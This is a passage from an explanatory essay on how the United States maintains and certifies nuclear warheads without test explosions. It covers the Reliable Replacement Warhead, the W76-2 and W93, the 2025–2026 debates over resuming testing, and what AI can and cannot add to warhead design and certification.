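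Cold War designers had sought the most power for a given weight, often at the expense of margin. By 2004 missiles carried fewer warheads than they were built for, which left room for heavier ones. The new warhead was to use that room for larger margins, less hazardous materials that were easier to manufacture, and better protection against accident and theft. It would do the same military job as the weapon it replaced. Supporters hoped the extra margin would make a return to testing less likely, but critics feared that the military would one day insist on testing a warhead that had never been exploded.

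Livermore and Los Alamos produced competing designs to replace some of the W76 warheads on Trident missiles, and Sandia worked with both teams. In March 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's, mainly because it was more confident that it could certify that design without an underground test. Livermore's design changed the package but stayed within the range already tested, and the NNSA considered it easier to support with old test data.

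Congress asked JASON to examine how the laboratories would certify the warhead. In a summary released later in 2007, JASON found that certification was not yet assured. The laboratories still had to study how the warhead might fail and how new manufacturing processes might affect its performance. They also needed to understand some of the proposed safety and security features better. JASON did not say that certification without a test was impossible. Its 1995 panel had expressed high confidence in the existing weapons, but in 2007 JASON did not yet have that confidence in the replacement, even though the designers had specifically made it easy to certify.

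In December 2007 Congress refused further money for the warhead and provided $15 million for work on the certification problems that JASON had raised. Besides the technical doubts, many members thought the administration should first explain what nuclear weapons the country needed after the Cold War, and some feared that a new warhead would undermine American efforts to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Replacing the old warheads had also become less urgent. The National Research Council cites studies that put the minimum lifetime of their plutonium cores at 85 to 100 years, much longer than earlier estimates, so they could stay in service.

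The program had not recovered by July 2008, when Robinson (2008) repeated an earlier warning that fielding "first-of-a-kind new devices" without testing would be the hardest challenge for stewardship. Congress provided no money for 2009 either, and President Barack Obama's administration ended the program that year, before anyone had built a Reliable Replacement Warhead for the stockpile. The program showed that the laboratories were willing to design a changed package for deployment without a test, as NRDC had predicted, but not whether they could have certified one.

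### Old weapons and altered ones in 2012

The old weapons did better than Barker had feared. In 2012 the National Research Council found that the laboratories were technically better able to maintain them without tests than the Academies had expected ten years earlier. Barker had warned that factories might be unable to reproduce old parts, as when the Navy tried to restart production of a rocket motor for its Polaris missiles. One of the Council's examples was much like this. When the NNSA began to refurbish the W76, it had great difficulty making one of the warhead's materials again, years after production had stopped. By 2008 it had restored and recertified the process without a nuclear test.

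The review also described a change of attitude toward altered designs. In 2002 the Academies had advised against changes to the nuclear explosive package. Ten years later, the National Research Council reported that the government was seriously considering such changes to add safety and security features or increase margins. It distinguished three ways to extend a warhead's life:

- *Refurbishment* keeps the nuclear parts or replaces them with nearly identical ones. This is a rebuilt old weapon.
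- *Reuse* brings in nuclear parts from a different warhead that was once in service. Each part has a test history, but the combination may be new.
- *Replacement* uses nuclear parts based on tested designs but possibly different from them in some respects. This is a changed package within the tested range, like the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

The reviewers thought that reuse and replacement could be credible if designers stayed within the range of American tests. They warned, however, that some of the proposed safety and security improvements would need more scientific understanding than existed at the time. The Obama administration adopted a more cautious policy in 2010. It strongly preferred refurbishment or reuse and would consider replacement only when it could not meet critical goals any other way.

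This change partly supports NRDC's view. NRDC had expected better simulation to encourage the government to alter nuclear explosive packages, and official reviewers now treated alterations as a reasonable choice. But NRDC had also feared more radical weapons, and the reviewers accepted only changes within the tested range.

### The W76-2 and the W93

In February 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would convert a small number of Trident warheads to a much lower yield. Officials feared that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war because it believed the United States would not answer with a much larger one. Robinson had made a similar argument in 1999. The NNSA completed the first converted warhead, the W76-2, in February 2019, and a year later the Pentagon confirmed that the Navy had deployed it.

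The W76-2 went from announcement to deployment in about two years without a nuclear test. It gave the United States a new military option, but it began as a refurbished W76, a type with a long test record. It is the clearest case of a weapon that critics of stewardship would call new and defenders would call a modification. The lower yield suggests some change in how its nuclear explosive package works. Officials have released few details, so it is unclear whether the package is closer to an unchanged one with a new use or to a changed one within the range already tested.

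The W93, which the Trump administration proposed in 2020 as an additional warhead for submarine missiles, is more ambitious. It would have a new casing to carry it through the atmosphere, and it is the first American warhead in decades to receive a new number rather than a variant of an old one. The NNSA says that the main nuclear components will be based on currently deployed or previously tested designs, and that it will not need a nuclear test to certify the warhead. By this description, the W93 has a changed nuclear package that stays within the range of tested designs, much like the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

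As of 2026, the W93 is still in development, and the NNSA does not plan to produce the first one until the mid-2030s. So far, the United States has deployed the B61-11 and the W76-2 without testing them, and both rely heavily on existing nuclear packages. The W93 could become the first American warhead deployed since 1992 with a substantially redesigned package. How hard it will be to certify depends on how far the final design departs from tested ones, and the government has not made that public.

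## Artificial intelligence and the dispute since 2025

George Miller designed nuclear weapons at Livermore in the 1970s and later directed the laboratory. He co-wrote its 1987 report on faulty designs, and in March 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for tighter limits on testing. He has since changed his mind, and his *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller 2025) concludes that the United States does not currently need test explosions to keep high confidence in its weapons.

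Miller wrote that stewardship works on the condition that changes are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and leave enough margin. Until now the laboratories have stayed well within that limit. Miller says the weapons they have refurbished are no more new than "a refurbished 1980's Chevrolet". The laboratories are only beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones, a description that fits the W93.

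More computing power has not removed the limits of simulation. In the 1990s, the laboratories expected to need a 10,000-fold increase, and Miller estimates that computing power has grown ten-million-fold over thirty years. In the testing era, designers often had to adjust a simulation separately for different tests of the same family of weapons. Now one version can match the records of a broad category of designs, often with little adjustment. But Miller says reproducing the whole test record with a single approach is still "beyond the state of the art." That gives scientists less reason to trust a prediction for a device unlike any already tested.

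Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories. The people who assess the weapons have to understand what they do not know, and they have no explosive tests to reveal their mistakes. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, because they would probably succeed and make everyone even more confident.

### The renewed arguments

Miller was replying to Mark Schneider's *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in September 2025. In the passages Miller quotes, Schneider argues that more than 30 years without tests have made American weapons less reliable. He compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flying them. He also calls certification "a quasi-political exercise" and says the laboratories have developed vested interests.

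Like the National Academies, Miller points out that the tests never statistically proved reliability. Experts always relied on judgment to certify warheads, using the tests as one source among several. He adds that almost all modern airplanes fly as designed the first time. That is a poor argument for skipping the test flight, but Schneider's comparison is also weak when applied to rebuilt warheads, because they copy designs that have already been tested. The comparison suits a new nuclear explosive package much better, and Miller's own condition partly supports it in that case.

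The two also disagree about the cost of testing. Schneider says that a year's operating budget for the Livermore laser would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile, and even to develop new weapons. Miller puts the laser's budget at about $400 million and the 1985 testing budget at $1.65 billion in today's money. The 1985 budget paid for a full year of regular testing, so a few tests might cost less, although Miller expects new regulations to raise the cost.

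On vested interests, Miller describes several layers of review. Livermore and Los Alamos check each other's weapons, internal teams look for mistakes, and a separate panel advises the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. But all these reviewers belong to the system or advise it, and outsiders cannot check their work because most of the evidence is secret. Miller recommends an extensive external review with access to the classified data, and says the last one took place in 1999.

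Prager and Córdova Carrizales criticize stewardship from the opposite side. In April 2026 they wrote that it "violates the spirit of the treaty", because the United States learns more about nuclear explosions from the program than it did from testing. They see a growing emphasis on new designs since 2018. Research and technology funding for the program rose from $2 billion in 2019 to $4.2 billion in the budget request for 2026. They would prefer a smaller program that keeps the weapons safe and secure without testing, but accepts slightly less assurance that they are reliable.

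Their claim about knowledge, like the Energy Department's similar one, holds for the separate steps of an explosion but not for an untested design as a whole. Their stronger argument is that new concepts or large design changes could create pressure inside the United States to resume testing, to make sure they work. Miller's condition gives a technical reason to expect this, since the further a design departs from the test record, the less the laboratories can vouch for it without a nuclear test.

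### Whether any country has resumed testing

No country had openly resumed nuclear test explosions by early December 2026. The latest known test was North Korea's, on 3 September 2017, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*. North Korea announced a halt to its tests in 2018, but its leader, Kim Jong Un, said in January 2020 that he no longer felt bound by it. In September 2026, North Korea dismissed an international appeal to stop testing as a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

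The American position is uncertain. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A Hoover Institution commentary takes this to mean tests comparable to those that the United States attributes to Russia and China. In *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says that the White House and the NNSA have not explained which tests the president meant. He also cites an internal NNSA plan from February 2026 to carry out the order before the end of 2028. Yet the NNSA and Strategic Command have said that there is no technical or military need for explosive tests. In September 2026 the NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada, which it describes as chemical and meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

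The accusations against Russia and China concern very small explosions. According to VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that both countries had been testing. US officials date one Chinese explosion to 22 June 2020 and estimate its yield at ten tons of TNT. China and Russia deny the charges. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data inconclusive and says no one has independently confirmed the accusations.

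Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but only once the treaty is in force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organization, described the rehearsal in an interview with Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states allow for a return to nuclear testing", 2026).

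Even if the accusations are true, such small tests would reveal little about a new weapon. Miller says that test data lose value as the yield falls, and that well-instrumented experiments with no nuclear yield are more useful to the United States than the smallest nuclear tests.

Some calls for testing have nothing to do with warhead design. *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey urged the United States to resume nuclear tests to learn how well modern technology would withstand them. A better simulation of the warhead would not show this.

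### What officials want from AI

On 24 November 2025, less than a month after ordering tests, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams (2026) says in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the laboratories will use it to improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production. He wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned.

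Williams argues that if the United States can "quickly field bespoke nuclear weapons", its rivals will have less reason to develop novel weapons of their own. He acknowledges that tailored weapons raise questions about an arms race, but says the country is in a "capabilities race" instead. Prager and Córdova Carrizales expect rivals to have more reason to develop such weapons. China is building a laser fusion laboratory with an experimental bay about 50 percent larger than Livermore's, which they see as a possible sign that stewardship already contributes to an arms race. Neither side has much direct evidence about what motivates foreign governments.

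Williams had told Congress in 2025, "I would not advise testing," and expressed confidence in the laboratories' existing experiments and simulations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. He does not say that AI will replace test explosions, but together his statements imply that he hopes to field new weapons without exploding them first. He does not say whether those weapons would have new nuclear explosive packages or old ones in new casings.

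His main example is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle, not a warhead, that measures the heat and vibration a weapon would meet on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, engineers used AI to design the internal structure, place sensors and other components, and improve resistance to heat and stress. They then printed the 11-foot cone's metal body in less than six days. Williams says the laboratories used a commercial AI model with safeguards adapted for national security work, and that they run it on classified computers cut off from outside networks.

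Aires Tide has flown only in drop tests. Sandia describes one drop of a half-size version from a balloon on 19 May 2026. NNSA (2026) reports two successful flights that month, from 32,000 feet. A fall from that height is much gentler than a missile warhead's return through the atmosphere. Sandia calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production.

The agency says that Aires Tide cost one-fifteenth as much as a traditionally made vehicle and took one-seventh of the time. Sandia's dates suggest a smaller gain in speed, from about two years to five months, or roughly five times faster. That is still a large saving for equipment that engineers can build, drop and correct. The treaty allows them to repeat that cycle as often as they like for everything outside the nuclear explosive package, but for the package itself they can repeat only the design work.

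### Speed and evidence

Test explosions provided evidence of whether a prediction was right or wrong, so an argument that AI removes the need for them has to show that AI provides such evidence too. AI offers designers at least three advantages: they can search through more possible designs, run faster substitutes for their simulations, and finish engineering and production sooner. Each of these could be valuable without providing any evidence that a prediction is right or wrong.

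A person searching for a new design might examine a few dozen variations, while a computer can compare thousands and pick the one with the best predicted score. The more candidates it compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the simulation overrates. If 1,000 designs would all really score 100, and the simulation's errors are random and independent with a standard deviation of 10, the highest predicted score will be about 132 on average, although that design is no better than the rest. The errors of similar designs are usually related, which reduces the effect, but errors also tend to grow outside the tested range, so a search that extends beyond it may select the designs that the simulation overrates most.

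A careful search could still make certification easier. If designers keep the search within the tested range and look for large margins, they may find a package that works even if the prediction of its performance is rather wrong. This was the idea behind the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Such a design may need less evidence for certification, although the search itself adds none.

Surrogate models, which approximate a slower simulation, make such searches practical. Researchers run the full simulation many times with different inputs and train a machine-learning model on the results. The model can then estimate the result for a new input almost at once. This speed also lets researchers vary every uncertain input and see how widely the results spread, which helps them estimate the uncertainty.

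But a surrogate learns from the simulation, so it reproduces the simulation's errors and adds some of its own. For example, a weapon might need to score at least 100 and actually score 90, while the simulation predicts 120 because its programmers left out some effect. A good surrogate will also predict about 120. A million runs may all fall between 115 and 125, and this narrow spread will look like certainty, although it shows only how much the answer depends on the inputs that the researchers varied. This problem is inferred from how surrogates work, and no one has reported it in a weapons program, but it could plausibly lead to the overconfidence that Miller fears.

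AI may have its largest practical effect by speeding up engineering and production. Miller calls the production complex the major bottleneck and describes it as "fragile at best". He recalls joining the team for the B77 bomb in 1974. Its design used concepts that the available tools could not handle, and it did not perform as expected. The team then designed, built and tested an entirely new version in about four months, with no AI and very little computing power by today's standards. Miller tells the story to show what good organization and a capable factory can do. It also shows the value of being able to test, since the designers learned from tests that they had been wrong and that their replacement worked.

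Faster production would therefore help most with weapons that need no new nuclear evidence, such as a proven package in a new casing. The B61-11 and the W76-2 show that the military has uses for weapons whose nuclear packages are largely old. If Williams's bespoke weapons are of this kind, AI could help produce them much sooner without changing what simulation can prove.

### How AI could reduce uncertainty

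The best argument on the other side is that AI can help scientists learn from experiments, including new ones. No one is adding to the record of American explosions, but scientists can still learn more from it. For decades, when Livermore's designers simulated old tests, the results appeared to violate the conservation of energy. They solved this problem after testing had ended, with better theory, better simulations and laboratory experiments. Miller says that such work has replaced adjustable numbers in the simulations with physical models based on data. A simulation that is adjusted less to fit particular tests should be more trustworthy for designs somewhat different from those tested, even without another explosion.

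Livermore's laser provides the clearest public example of AI doing something similar. In December 2022 a shot achieved ignition, meaning the fusion fuel released more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Before the experiment, Brian Spears and colleagues had combined simulations, machine learning and the results of earlier shots to estimate the probability of ignition at more than 70 percent. They described the forecast in *Predicting Fusion Ignition at the National Ignition Facility with Physics-Informed Deep Learning* (2025).

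The researchers used real measurements to correct the simulation's errors, so their method did more than reproduce the simulation faster. But one success cannot show that 70 percent was the right forecast, because 50 or 95 percent would have looked reasonable too. The team also had data from similar earlier shots, so the forecast did not go far beyond what had already been tested. Predictions further from existing data can be wrong. Simulations had predicted that the laser's first ignition campaign would work, but it ended in 2012 without success, and scientists needed ten more years of experiments to achieve ignition.

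For warheads, the same method could reduce uncertainty about any step that a laboratory can reproduce, and help researchers choose the most informative experiments. It cannot reduce uncertainty as much about how all the steps work together at full scale, because the only direct measurements of that come from past nuclear tests. How far the tested range could widen depends on which of these uncertainties is larger for a particular design, and that information is not in the public record.

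*Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape*, the National Academies' 2023 report on the NNSA's computing needs, recommended more research on AI for scientific prediction, manufacturing and the control of experiments. It also called for work on machine-learning methods that could give the level of confidence the agency's applications require. AI has improved enormously since 2023, but researchers still need measurements to show whether a more capable model's predictions about an untested weapon are right.

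### The old fear and the unequal test record

The disarmament groups of the 1990s feared that better tools would lead to new weapons. Prager and Córdova Carrizales have revived that criticism without mentioning AI. Kimball (2026) does discuss AI in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, but he is concerned with its use in command and control, where it could rush or mislead the people who decide whether to launch. The link between AI and the fear about design is therefore an inference, though Williams's article makes it an easy one to draw. In 1994 officials said they were designing no new weapons, but the head of the NNSA now promotes AI as a way to field them quickly.

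AI might also increase the pressure to test. If designers can produce many promising concepts outside the range of past tests, military leaders may want some of them, and the laboratories may be unable to certify any without a nuclear test. This is also an inference, but it follows from Miller's condition and the pressure that Prager and Córdova Carrizales describe.

Countries that have run few nuclear tests should gain less from AI in designing nuclear packages, because they have fewer results against which to check simulations and so can trust a narrower range of designs. Fast surrogate models and large design searches do not supply the missing test data. Prager and Córdova Carrizales count 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for Russia, 210 for France, 45 each for Britain and China, and fewer than ten for each of the other nuclear-armed countries. A country with few tests could still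 use AI to improve missiles and factories, and it might accept a weapon in which it had less confidence.

Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full test explosions, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up.
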